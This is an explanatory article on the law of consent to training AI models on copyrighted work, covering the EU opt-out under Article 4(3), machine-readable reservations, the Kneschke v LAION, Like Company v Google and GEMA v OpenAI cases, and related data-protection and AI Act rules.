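# Opt-in and opt-out rules for using creative work to train AI: law, signals, licensing and effects

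## Four rules on consent to AI training

Opt-in and opt-out rules determine whether a company may train an AI model on a piece of writing, a picture or a recording when the owner has neither agreed nor objected. Generative models, which produce text, images or music, learn from very large collections of existing material, much of it under copyright. These rules matter because a developer that gathers billions of web pages does not ask each owner first, and many owners never learn that anyone copied their work.

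Four rules on consent are in use or have been proposed, and they differ in what happens when the rightholder says nothing. Under the first, the developer may not train on the work. Under the second, the developer may train on it until the rightholder objects. Under the third and fourth, the rightholder cannot refuse, but the fourth requires the developer to pay. The rightholder is the person or company that holds the copyright in a work, and need not be its author or run the website where it appears.

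People feel strongly about the choice. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), by the U.S. Copyright Office, the federal agency that advises Congress on copyright, draws on more than 10,000 public comments. In one, the venture capital firm a16z warned that copyright liability would kill or badly hamper the development of AI models. In another, the Copyright Alliance, which represents creators and copyright owners, predicted ruined licensing markets and a flood of low-quality substitutes.

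### From a news page to a trained model

Suppose a newspaper publishes an article on its website. The newspaper usually owns the copyright in the text, but a freelance photographer may own the copyright in the photograph beside it.

A crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, makes the first outside copy. An AI company may run its own crawler, but very often it gets the text from Common Crawl, an organisation that crawls the web and gives the results away. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a count of over 250 billion pages from 17 years. Scraped collections, including Common Crawl's, made up 82% by weight of the training mix for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Developers call such material "publicly available", but the Office points out that this is not the same as authorised.

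Next, the AI company or an outside group turns the raw crawl into a dataset. Filters remove duplicates and poor pages. Cleaning software strips navigation buttons and "Read more" links from the remaining pages. It sometimes also removes the author's name and the copyright notice, so nobody can tell from the text alone whose work it is. The builder then merges collections. The Pile, a dataset used to train a number of language models, samples from 22 collections, and builders often repeat favoured sources. By this stage, the builder may have half a dozen versions of the newspaper's article on its machines.

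To train a model, the AI company copies the finished dataset onto fast storage, and software feeds it to the model in batches. The model predicts a piece of the text, and the software measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The batches are also brief copies of the work, but whether they count as copies under American law depends on how long they last. One appeals court held that a program loaded into a computer's memory was a copy, while another held that video passing through a buffer for no more than 1.2 seconds was not.

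A model's weights may also contain a copy of a work it was trained on. Given only the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", one image model produced a nearly identical version of a portrait from its training data. When a model has memorised a work like this, the U.S. Copyright Office sees a strong argument that anyone who copies the weights also copies the work. Downloading a model copies its weights, and in spring 2025 one version of Meta's Llama 3 had over 6 million downloads in a month. If the model has kept nothing substantial of the work, the Office thinks that copying the weights does not infringe.

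The article can thus pass through three parties, and the company that trains on it may never have visited the newspaper's website. This is a problem for any rule that depends on the newspaper's objection. The crawler's operator encounters the objection when it fetches the page, but the developer may be working years later from a dataset that contains no record of it.

### The reproduction right and its exceptions

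Copyright gives its owner the exclusive right to do certain things with a work or allow others to do them. Training mainly involves the right of reproduction, which a 2001 EU directive defines very broadly. The owner may authorise or prohibit reproduction "by any means and in any form", even if the copy is temporary or includes only part of the work. A copy counts even if nobody reads it. In American law, a claimant must show ownership of a valid copyright and copying of original parts of the work. Deleting the copy after training does not undo the infringement.

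Hardly anyone disputes that crawling and dataset building involve copying, but there is more disagreement about training itself. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study funded by Google, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) argue that training as such is not reproduction, because it encodes statistical patterns and does not fix anyone's protected expression. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General at the Court of Justice of the European Union, proposes solutions to cases before the judges decide them. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he finds acts of reproduction both before and during training, though he considered the training questions in his case hypothetical and cautioned that his view on such matters was sometimes provisional. The disagreement probably matters less than it seems to, because even if training is not reproduction, the downloaded page and the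 dataset are still copies.

A copyright exception lets a developer carry out a defined act without a licence from the owner, and the developer owes nothing unless the law requires payment. The EU has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. It covers only works the copier can lawfully access. American law relies instead on fair use, a general standard under which a judge weighs four factors, including the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the work. Fair use is a defence, and the defendant has to prove it.

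Copyright exceptions have limits. A developer that lawfully copies an article for training can still infringe copyright if its model reproduces the article for a user. Copyright is also territorial, so the law of the place where a copy is made generally governs it. Treaties limit the exceptions a country may create. Under the "three-step test", an exception must be a special case, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder.

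### What each rule asks of owners and developers

Under a permission rule, or opt-in, training on a work is unlawful unless the rightholder has agreed. Under an opt-out rule it is lawful unless the rightholder has objected in the form that the law requires. A free-use rule makes training lawful whether or not the rightholder objects, within legal limits. A paid-use rule, which lawyers call a statutory licence, also dispenses with consent but obliges the developer to pay a set rate. National procedure affects who has to prove what, but the usual pattern looks like this:

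| Rule | Effect of silence | Who must act | Who pays | What each side must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission (opt-in) | Training is unlawful | The developer, by finding the rightholder and getting agreement | The developer, at a negotiated price | Rightholder: ownership and copying. Developer: a licence |
| Opt-out | Training is lawful | The rightholder, by objecting in the required form | Nobody, unless the rightholder objects and then sells a licence | Rightholder: ownership, copying and a valid objection. Developer: that it met the exception's other conditions |
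| Free use | Training is lawful, as it would be after an objection | Nobody | Nobody | Rightholder: ownership and copying. Developer: that the use stayed within the legal limits |
| Paid use (statutory licence) | Training is lawful and payment falls due | The developer, by declaring its use and paying | The developer, at the set rate | Rightholder: a claim to a share. Developer: that it has paid what it owes |

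No legislature has to enact a permission rule, because it applies whenever the reproduction right applies and no exception covers the copying. It is formally the most protective of the four rules, but as under the others, the owner still has to prove copying into a dataset that the developer may keep private. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news portals, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot and alleged, among other things, that Google had trained the underlying models on its articles. Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court of Justice to declare the training questions inadmissible, partly because nothing showed that Google had used those articles for training.

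An owner who objects under an opt-out rule is in roughly the same position as every owner under a permission rule, and can refuse permission or sell it. The rules differ for owners who don't object, including those who would have objected if they had known how. An objection made after a crawler has collected the work also does little about the copies already in circulation.

Free use is more certain in Japan and Singapore, which have written exceptions into statute, than in the United States, where a developer gets the same freedom only if its fair-use defence succeeds. The developer may not know whether it will succeed until a court rules, and one ruling may not cover everything it does with a work. The U.S. Copyright Office holds that initial training, later training and other uses of the same work may each need their own analysis.

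Paid use replaces the owner's veto with a claim to money. The legal scholar Nicola Lucchi proposed a version of this rule in a July 2025 study for the European Parliament. The proposal would create a new EU exception for training generative AI and attach to it an "unwaivable right to equitable remuneration", according to PC Gamer's *EU-commissioned study on generative AI and copyright*. Because the right would be unwaivable, a publisher or platform with more bargaining power could not make authors sign it away. Someone would still have to set the rate and decide how much each author's work had contributed.

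A country can apply two of these rules at once. EU law lets research organisations mine works they have lawful access to for scientific research, and owners cannot opt out. Companies fall under the opt-out rule. In 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court applied the research exception to LAION, a non-profit group that had copied a photographer's picture while building an image dataset. LAION distributes links and captions, not pictures, so a company that wants to train on the dataset must download the pictures itself and respect any valid objection. British law separates the two groups more sharply, because it has an exception for non-commercial research and applies the permission rule to commercial training.

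### Training and live retrieval

A chatbot can use the newspaper's article without having trained on it. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, the system looks up text relevant to a user's question and passes both to the model. The developer may have copied the text into a database beforehand, or the system may fetch the page from the web when the user asks. The researchers who introduced the method used a database of Wikipedia articles cut into 100-word chunks. The U.S. Copyright Office finds that both approaches involve copying. Copies of pages fetched from the web may be short-lived, although many chat systems keep a conversation history that can preserve the retrieved text.

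Training and retrieval affect a publisher differently. An article used in training is a tiny part of a vast sample, whereas a retrieval system picks out that article for what it reports, and the user may then have no need to visit the newspaper's site.

Szpunar's opinion in the Like Company case, of 3 November 2026, also separates them in law. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), its press release on the opinion, he considers training generally lawful under the mining exception but thinks live retrieval can infringe the special right that EU law gives press publishers over online use of their publications. For the reproduction part of that right, he would have courts look at the chatbot's answer and at how it got the article, in particular whether it circumvented an effective barrier such as a paywall.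 The answer may relay the article's facts, which nobody owns, but may not reuse its wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. The company behind the chatbot would be liable if such use is inherent in its business model, or if it has taken no credible and effective steps against it. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

Publishers can also make this distinction with technical signals. Many sites use robots.txt, a text file at the site's root that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. A newspaper can bar a crawler that gathers training data and admit one that fetches pages for live answers, as long as the AI company runs the two under separate names.

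### Personal data

Data protection law gives the people named in an article rights that are separate from copyright. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires anyone who processes personal data to have a legal basis, and consent is only one of several. AI developers commonly rely on another, "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their own interest against the rights of the people concerned. Those people can object in certain cases under Article 21, so this is also an opt-out, but it belongs to the person described rather than the owner of the text. Lawyers have disputed whether training fits this basis, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), and a pending amendment would settle the point. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law outlined in *Explaining Digital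 Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed a negotiating position under which a new Article 88bis would let developers process personal data to build and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. In *AI* (2026), the campaign group noyb calls this "digital expropriation" and complains that the safeguards in the text, including the right to object, would apply even if the article did not mention them. The amendment is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to fix its position in February 2027, and *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported in early October that its camps were still far apart.

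### How many countries expressly allow training

Cullen International, a firm that tracks regulation, has compared how copyright law treats AI in 14 jurisdictions. Seven are in Asia (China, India, Japan, Korea, Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan), and the others are the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Brazil, South Africa and Australia. It found that only four, the EU, Japan, Singapore and the United States, explicitly allow training on copyright material. Including the United States is a little generous, because training there relies on fair use, and the fair-use statute gives judges a list of factors without mentioning AI. Most of the other ten prohibit such training, are still debating it or have no provision on it. Having no provision usually means that permission is required, because the reproduction right already applies unless an older exception covers the copying.

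Cullen International also found no fully operational, mandatory opt-out mechanism anywhere. The EU has the most structured arrangement, but it lacks an agreed technical standard for machine-readable objections. None of the 14 jurisdictions operates a specific scheme to compensate rightholders for unauthorised training. India has proposed one that would combine a mandatory blanket licence with a statutory right to remuneration, but it has set no date for a decision.

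## The European Union's opt-out and what counts as a valid one

The EU's opt-out comes from the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market, which required every member state to add two exceptions for text and data mining to its national law. Article 3 covers scientific research and Article 4 covers everything else. Legislators agreed on both before generative AI was a commercial product, and lawyers still dispute whether training such a model counts as mining. If it does, an owner who wants to refuse has to make a valid reservation, which the directive explains in only one sentence. National parliaments have since worded that sentence differently, and courts in Germany, the Netherlands and Hungary have begun to interpret it.

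### Who may mine, and when the owner can refuse

Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, copy works for text and data mining for scientific research. A research organisation must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. It does not qualify if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to the results. Anyone may use Article 4 for any purpose, so commercial developers rely on it.

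Both articles apply only to works that the copier can lawfully access. Under the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that courts use to interpret it, these include works under a subscription, open-access material and anything freely available online. A free preview on a photo agency's website therefore counts as lawfully accessible, even if the agency wants no bots there. According to Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), Advocate General Szpunar would exclude obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, which offer unauthorised copies of books and papers. This leaves the status of articles pasted without permission into ordinary blogs unclear, and crawlers will pick those up too.

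Article 4(3) contains the opt-out. The exception does not apply if rightholders have "expressly reserved" the use of their works "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content on the public web. The words "such as" suggest that other forms might be valid. Recital 18 is stricter and accepts only machine-readable means for online content, but it gives a website's terms and conditions as an example. This has caused a lot of trouble because it could mean that a ban in a site's terms is valid, or that it is valid only if software can process the terms.

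Owners cannot opt out of research mining because Article 3 contains no reservation clause. They cannot prohibit it by contract either, because Article 7(1) makes any term that conflicts with Article 3 unenforceable. The justification in the recitals is that the harm to owners should be minimal because only research bodies benefit. For the same reason, according to the recitals, member states should not provide for compensation.

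Article 4 has no such protection against contracts. As Lawenda points out in *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), a website's terms may therefore exclude commercial mining too. A contract claim could help an owner whose terms fail as a reservation, but the owner would have to show that the developer had accepted the terms. That is easier to show if the developer opened an account than if its crawler only fetched the page.

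### The AI Act and models trained abroad

Under the directive, an owner who has opted out must bring and prove a copyright claim to enforce the opt-out. The EU's AI Act adds a duty that a regulator can enforce. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and serve as the basis for other products, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4(3) of the directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies".

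A recital to the Act extends this duty to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the copying took place. This is meant to stop developers from gaining an advantage by training in countries with looser rules. But because copyright is territorial, an owner cannot normally use European copyright against copies a company makes on a server in Virginia. Szpunar treats protection against training outside the Union as a separate question of copyright law. The AI Act gives the European Commission a reason to fine the developer but gives the owner no new claim for infringement.

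The legal basis for this reach is also weaker than it looks. Recitals help to interpret a law but cannot create a duty on their own, and Article 53(1)(c) refers only to complying with "Union law on copyright". A developer that trained lawfully in Japan could argue that it had not broken Union law.

Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, to show how they meet their duties. Measure 1.3 of its copyright chapter commits signatories to using crawlers that follow robots.txt. Signatories must also respect other machine-readable protocols if a standards body has adopted them, or if they are state of the art and widely used by rightholders. The Commission plans to publish a list of agreed protocols and update it at least every two years, according to the law firm CMS in *AI Training vs Copyright* (2026), but had not published it by October 2026.

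The Code does not settle what a valid reservation is. Measure 1.3(2) leaves owners free to object by other appropriate means, and a recital states that following the Code does not amount to complying with copyright law. A signatory could obey every robots.txt file it encounters and still infringe if it missed an objection made elsewhere that a court later accepts.

### One sentence under five national laws

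Lawenda compares the wording of Article 4(3) in five countries. Suppose a travel publisher runs the same website in all five. Its terms of use include the sentence "No one may use the content of this site to train AI," but it has put nothing in robots.txt or the pages' metadata. In December 2026 a company copies the articles to train a commercial model. The sentence is certainly express, so whether it is a valid opt-out depends on its form.

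| Country | What the law requires for online content | Is the sentence enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | A reservation is effective only in machine-readable form | Not for a download in 2021, uncertain for one in 2026 |
| Poland | An express reservation in a machine-readable format, together with metadata | Almost certainly not |
| Czech Republic | An express reservation by machine-readable means | Only if ordinary prose is machine-readable |
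| Hungary | An objection in advance, in machine-readable form | Only if ordinary prose is machine-readable and the sentence was there before the copying |
| Slovakia | An express reservation, with no requirement of form | Yes on the wording, less clearly in the light of the directive |

Poland is the clearest case. It implemented the directive in 2024, more than three years late, and its provision is the most demanding of the five. The provision takes its definition of a machine-readable format from a 2021 law on open government data and also requires metadata. A sentence of plain Polish in the terms of use has no metadata, and even a bare line in robots.txt may not meet both conditions.

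The Slovak statute should favour the publisher, since it requires only an express reservation. But national courts have to read it in conformity with the directive, and a Slovak judge could use Recital 18 to bring back the machine-readable requirement. In the other three countries, the argument is about whether "machine-readable" refers to a text's format or to software's ability to understand it. Hungary also requires the publisher to object before the copying takes place, so a sentence added after a crawler's visit comes too late for the copies already taken.

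The publisher cannot choose which country's law applies. If a company downloads the Slovak site to a server in Frankfurt, the publisher may have to argue its case under German law. An owner may never learn where a crawler made its copies, so to be safe across the EU it has to satisfy the strictest national law.

### Kneschke v LAION

In the leading case on the form of a reservation, Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer in Berlin, sued the German non-profit LAION for an injunction over one photograph. In the second half of 2021, LAION took a list of image addresses from an existing American dataset, downloaded the images and used software to check each one against its description. It filtered out poor matches and published the remaining 5.85 billion pairs of addresses and descriptions. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translation of the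 court's press release, sets out these facts. LAION had downloaded a preview of Kneschke's picture from the website of a photo agency, which had barred access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024 under the research exception. It did not have to decide whether the agency's ban was valid against commercial mining, but it remarked in its judgment that a disclaimer in natural language may be machine-readable. At the hearing, the judges had seemed to accept that the ban was express enough, according to Wolters Kluwer's blog post *Machine readable or not?*, which asked whether even "all rights reserved" might then count.

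A good argument supports that remark, since a company whose models understand English can hardly claim that its software cannot read a ban written in English. But the legal scholar João Pedro Quintais, whom Lawenda cites, calls the court's view "contrary to Recital 18".

Kneschke lost again before the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court in Hamburg on 10 December 2025. This time the judges relied on the general exception as well as the research exception, so the form of the reservation mattered. heise online's *AI Training* reported that the agency's ban appeared in natural language in both the terms of use and the site's source code. The court required Kneschke to show that the ban was machine-readable in 2021 and held that he had not. LAION's program could compare a picture with a caption, but that did not establish that software could also evaluate long terms of use.

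Law firms interpret this differently. Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker* reports that natural language is not sufficient and that a reservation must be "machine-actionable", meaning that software can act on it as well as read it. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* finds a standard that changes with technology, so the same words could become valid once software can interpret them reliably. The federal court's summary fits the second reading better, because it attributes Kneschke's failure to what he could show about the second half of 2021.

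If Bird & Bird are right, an invalid ban can become valid without any change to its wording. Language models can now read terms of use easily, so a company that downloads Kneschke's picture today, using LAION's link, would be in a weaker position than LAION was. It might still argue that running a language model over the terms of every site it crawls is too slow or expensive to be reasonably required, a point the Hamburg ruling does not settle.

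A valid opt-out would not have helped Kneschke against LAION, because the research exception alone was enough to protect LAION. The court regarded building the dataset as applied research, a methodical and verifiable step towards later knowledge. Commercial developers can use the dataset too, but that made no difference because no private company had a decisive influence over LAION, according to the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's press release, *KI und Urheberrecht*. Kneschke was not entitled to payment either, because the legislature had chosen not to attach any to the exception. A research body can therefore lawfully ignore an opt-out and then publish a dataset that companies use to decide what to download, which is hard to reconcile with the directive's assumption that research mining does minimal harm.

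The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction and stressed that the case was about the dataset, not any AI later trained on it. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, Kneschke's lawyer argued that mining means evaluating large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining because it produced the information that the picture and text matched.

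Koch also said the court would have to refer any open questions about the directive to the Court of Justice of the European Union. A few days later Preiss, in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026), described the judges as poised to refer questions, including on machine-readable opt-outs. The decision is due on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). The judges may well decide to refer questions to the EU court, in which case Kneschke will have to wait for its answers before they rule on his claim.

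### The Amsterdam and Budapest rulings

Two other courts have considered robots.txt, in disputes that were not about training AI. In *DPG Media v HowardsHome*, a case newspaper publishers brought against a news monitoring service, the District Court of Amsterdam held in October 2024 that a robots.txt file excluding only certain AI crawlers was not a sufficient opt-out. The Budapest Court of Appeal ruled in December 2024 on a search engine's indexing of a website and, as Lawenda reports, accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection.

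The two rulings are compatible, since a court can accept robots.txt as a form of opt-out and still find that a particular file reserves too little. But the Dutch ruling is awkward for owners, because most who opt out through robots.txt name individual crawlers. Depending on the country, between 20% and 42% of the sites that Lawenda found opting out in this way name only one operator's crawlers. Under the Amsterdam court's approach, an owner who blocks only OpenAI may have reserved nothing against other companies. Blocking every crawler would avoid the problem, but it would also keep out the search engines that bring readers to the site.

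### Whose opt-out is it?

Article 4(3) refers to works that "their rightholders" have reserved, but rightholders often do not write the opt-out signal themselves. The Czech company Shoptet, for example, hosts online shops and writes their robots.txt files. Since about August 2026, its default setting has added a line refusing AI training, which stays unless the shop's owner changes the setting. Lawenda calls a signal that an intermediary sets on behalf of its users "delegated consent" and considers it an open legal question whether such a default counts as the rightholder's own decision.

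In a related case, the Hamburg appeal court attributed the photo agency's ban to Kneschke because the agency was a licensee acting within a contract. So the photographer does not have to write the reservation himself. A shop platform could argue that it also acts under a contract with its customers, who accept the default by leaving it in place.

The comparison is imperfect because a photo agency's business is licensing pictures, and a photographer who signs up expects it to control who uses them. A shop owner who signs up for a checkout page and a product catalogue may never have thought about AI training. If the product photographs came from the manufacturer, the owner may not hold the copyright either, and in that case neither the shop nor the platform is the rightholder. Conversely, a freelance photographer who objects to training cannot edit the robots.txt file of a newspaper that has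 published the picture and leaves its site open to crawlers.

A developer would take a risk by disregarding signals that it recognises as platform defaults, because a crawler cannot tell which shop owners have seen the setting and decided to keep it. Such defaults account for between 15% and 78% of the opt-outs on Lawenda's five national lists. A platform could remove much of the doubt by asking each new customer to choose, as the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare has done for new domains since July 2025.

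### The autumn 2026 consultation

The Commission is now considering whether to revise these rules, and in autumn 2026 it held a targeted consultation on copyright, creativity and innovation. Creative Commons, the organisation behind a widely used set of open licences, published its main points on 19 October. Its *Key Issues* (2026) criticises the lack of an agreed standard for reservations and says that existing tools such as robots.txt are not respected. It also says that anyone trying to comply finds it hard to determine a work's copyright status. It proposes a common standard and an EU registry of opt-outs.

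If a registry recorded objections by work and by rightholder, the freelance photographer could object without the newspaper's cooperation. But developers would need a reliable way to match the files in their datasets to the entries, and small owners would have another system to learn about and register with. The EU would also find it difficult to make registration the only valid way to object, because international copyright treaties forbid making protection depend on formalities.

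Creative Commons also asks the Commission to clarify and broaden the research exception in Article 3, partly to support AI development in the public interest, and to let researchers share the datasets they have mined so that others can reproduce their results. LAION published links, but under this proposal a research body might be able to share the works themselves. Owners would then have even more reason to ask how much their opt-outs protect them once a research organisation has made the first copy.

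## Does the European exception cover generative AI?

The rules on valid reservations matter only if Article 4 covers AI training. If it does not, the permission rule applies to commercial training throughout the EU, and owners are protected whether or not they block crawlers. The Court of Justice has not decided the question. One of its Advocates General has answered it largely in the developers' favour, while a court in Munich has ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorised.

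### What counts as mining

The 2019 directive defines mining broadly, as "any automated analytical technique" for getting information, including correlations, from digital text and data. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that both collecting a training corpus and copying it while developing a model fit this definition. Training software works through billions of sentences and adjusts the model's weights until they capture correlations between words. The definition does not limit what the developer then does with the result. Recital 18 also supports this reading, since it lists "the development of new applications or technologies" among the purposes of mining.

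Opponents answer that this ignores why the legislature allowed mining without payment. Suppose a company mines 10,000 medical papers to find out which drugs interact badly. It gets a finding about the papers, but doctors still need the papers themselves. A company that trains a model on 10,000 songs gets a model that writes songs, which it may sell to the film producers who would otherwise license the originals. Legislators in 2019 could accept copying like the medical company's because it did owners little harm, but they were not thinking about models that write songs. The Danish culture ministry's expert group objects more narrowly that the exceptions were not designed for models that memorise works permanently and on a large scale, according to Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law*.

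The AI Act is the best evidence for the broad reading. Its duty on model providers to respect reservations under Article 4(3) would be odd if Article 4 did not apply to them. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?* quotes a June 2025 draft report in which Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, called this reference to the directive "inadequate". But Voss was criticising the policy, and he seems to accept that the Act refers developers to the exception.

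Still, the Act's duty does not prove that the exception covers the copies a developer makes in training, because the duty would make sense even if the exception covered only the copies made while collecting data.

The consumer group Euroconsumers (2026) also points to national laws that apply the exception to generative AI, including one Italy passed in September 2025. These laws are weak evidence of what the exception covers, because a national parliament cannot widen an EU exception.

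### Szpunar's opinion in Like Company v Google

In Like Company's case, the Budapest court asked the Court of Justice, among other questions, whether the mining exception would permit training on the company's articles. The claim arose from an article on the company's Lake Balaton news site, which reported in July 2023 that a Hungarian singer, Kozsó, wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that when a user asked Gemini for a summary, the chatbot described a 25-metre-long pool that the article had not mentioned.

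Szpunar advises against answering the question, partly because evidence about training is missing, and a summary full of invented details provides little such evidence. Like Company also relied only on the press publishers' right and confirmed at the hearing that it claimed no copyright in the articles. The press publishers' right covers "online use", and in his view training is not an online use. A novelist or photographer would not face this second obstacle, because the ordinary reproduction right is not limited to online use.

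Szpunar still discusses training, for completeness. He first asks whether EU law can protect owners at all against training done outside the EU. It makes sense to start there, because if a developer made every copy in the United States, a European court might never need to consider the exception. Live retrieval is easier to connect to Europe, since the answer reaches a reader in Hungary wherever the servers are. Szpunar thinks the press publishers' right can apply to retrieval without breaching the principle of territoriality.

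In his view, where EU law applies to training, developers need either a licence or an exception because they reproduce works before and during training. He treats the trained model as a separate matter. He concludes from the mining exception's wording, context and purpose that it generally permits training. Cornelißen describes the limits he sets. Developers may not circumvent technical protection to get at works, and they must respect valid reservations, which may include a ban in a site's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

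An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court of Justice of the European Union, although the judges often follow one. They had not given judgment by early December 2026. The Court says its ruling will bind the Hungarian court and any other national court facing a similar problem. But if the judges accept Szpunar's main advice on training, they will declare the questions on training inadmissible and not decide whether the exception applies. His discussion of training would then remain an influential but non-binding opinion until another case reached the Court.

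Some scholars might prefer that to a hurried answer. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, a group of independent copyright academics warned that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which multinationals, mostly from outside Europe, offer AI as a service, while creators still lack a solution on consent and a fair share of the revenue.

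### The three-step test

Even if training fits the definition of mining, the three-step test might exclude it. Article 7(2) of the directive applies the test to both mining exceptions, and Kluwer Copyright Blog describes this "additional rule" as a backdoor for declaring them inapplicable to generative AI. The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test)* (2025) replies that the rule is not additional, because every copyright exception has to pass the test. On either view, a developer cannot rely on the exceptions if training fails any one of the steps.

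Szpunar goes through all three and concludes that the test "does not call for a different interpretation". Schrepel's *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026) lists the opinion's claims about the market, over half of which are made without a source. Several of the listed claims bear directly on the test.

Szpunar accepts that Article 4 is limited enough to count as a special case, since it permits copying only for mining, and only from works that the developer can lawfully access and whose owners have not reserved them. It still looks too broad to be special, because anyone may mine almost anything freely available online, for any purpose.

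**Normal exploitation.** An exception fails this step if it takes away a market from which owners would ordinarily earn money. Szpunar finds no conflict, but he acknowledges that a market for training licences already exists, and free training competes with it. The existence of that market is not enough to show a conflict. Some developers presumably bought licences because they did not know whether the exception protected them, and if every use that someone might pay for counted as normal exploitation, hardly any exception would pass this step. Owners can also reserve their works and continue to sell licences.

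Copyright owners may lose more to competition from songs and articles that models produce than to unsold training licences. Szpunar observes that copyright does not protect against competition as such. A new crime novel can take readers from an old one without infringing its copyright, and the same is presumably true of a novel written by a model. One issue at the hearing was whether a court should count competition from outputs against training. The copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz found one line of Szpunar's questions there "particularly problematic" (*An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?*, 2026). The opinion deals with training and a chatbot's answers separately.

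**Unreasonable prejudice.** The last step allows some harm to owners. Szpunar accepts that training without payment would reduce their licensing revenue, but notes that licensing works one by one would carry considerable transaction costs. Where those costs are high, he thinks a tariff may be preferable to individual deals. This fits the report of the 1967 conference at which states adopted the test for the Berne Convention. The report gave photocopying in companies as an example of a use that might not unreasonably prejudice authors if they received fair payment.

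Article 4 provides no payment, so an owner's main protection is the ability to opt out. The exception is fairly easy to defend on this step if opting out works. If crawlers ignore objections, or if many owners have no practical way to make them, training takes licensing revenue from owners who had no real chance to refuse, and Szpunar's conclusion becomes much harder to support. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that courts should apply the test case by case, which would let them take such failures into account but would leave developers unsure whether the exception covers a dataset until somebody sued.

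### Lyrics inside the model: GEMA v OpenAI

The Munich case concerns what remains in a model after training. GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA complained that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple prompts. OpenAI said its models reflected statistical correlations learned from the dataset as a whole and did not store particular texts. It also blamed users' prompts for the output and argued that the mining exceptions covered its conduct anyway, as Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains.

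The Munich Regional Court largely sided with GEMA on 11 November 2025. It found that ChatGPT 4 and 4o contained the lyrics in a reproducible form, and it treated this memorisation as reproduction in the legal sense. It held OpenAI responsible rather than its users. GEMA won an injunction, damages and a right to information. The court dismissed only the claim that ChatGPT had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

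Lawyers disagree about how much of the mining exception developers can still use after the ruling. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, reports that the exception covers copies made while building the training data but not the training of the model itself. That would put every generative model trained in Germany at risk. According to De Bandt's narrower account of the ruling, *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, the exception may cover training as long as the model does not memorise protected works.

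De Bandt's reading seems better. According to Mondaq's summary, the judges thought the exception covered temporary analysis but not lasting copies in a model. Their objection to lasting copies does not apply to a model that kept none of the lyrics. The court also did not need to rule on such a model, because it had found the lyrics in OpenAI's model.

On this reading, the Munich ruling is compatible with Szpunar's view that training is lawful as a rule. But developers cannot promise to avoid memorisation. Eunseo Hong of Courthouse News reported that when a judge at the Like Company hearing asked about the risk, one of Google's lawyers acknowledged that memorisation could not be completely ruled out in statistical systems. The lawyer added that there was no evidence of it for the articles in that case. So under the Munich approach, a developer may discover that it needed a licence for some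 of its data only after spending a great deal of money on training.

*Lost in (incidental) memorization* proposes treating memorised passages as unintentional errors and excusing them as "incidental inclusion", an exception for works that happen to appear in other material, like a painting in the background of a film scene. This is plausible for a stray sentence but harder to accept for a song that a chatbot reproduces almost in full whenever someone asks for it.

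Memorisation also makes an owner's case easier to prove. Like Company had no evidence that Google had used its articles, whereas GEMA could ask ChatGPT for a song and compare the answer with the original. The place of training may also matter less. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the order forbids OpenAI to store the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany. If weights count as copies, an owner can sue where a company hosts the model, even if the company trained it elsewhere.

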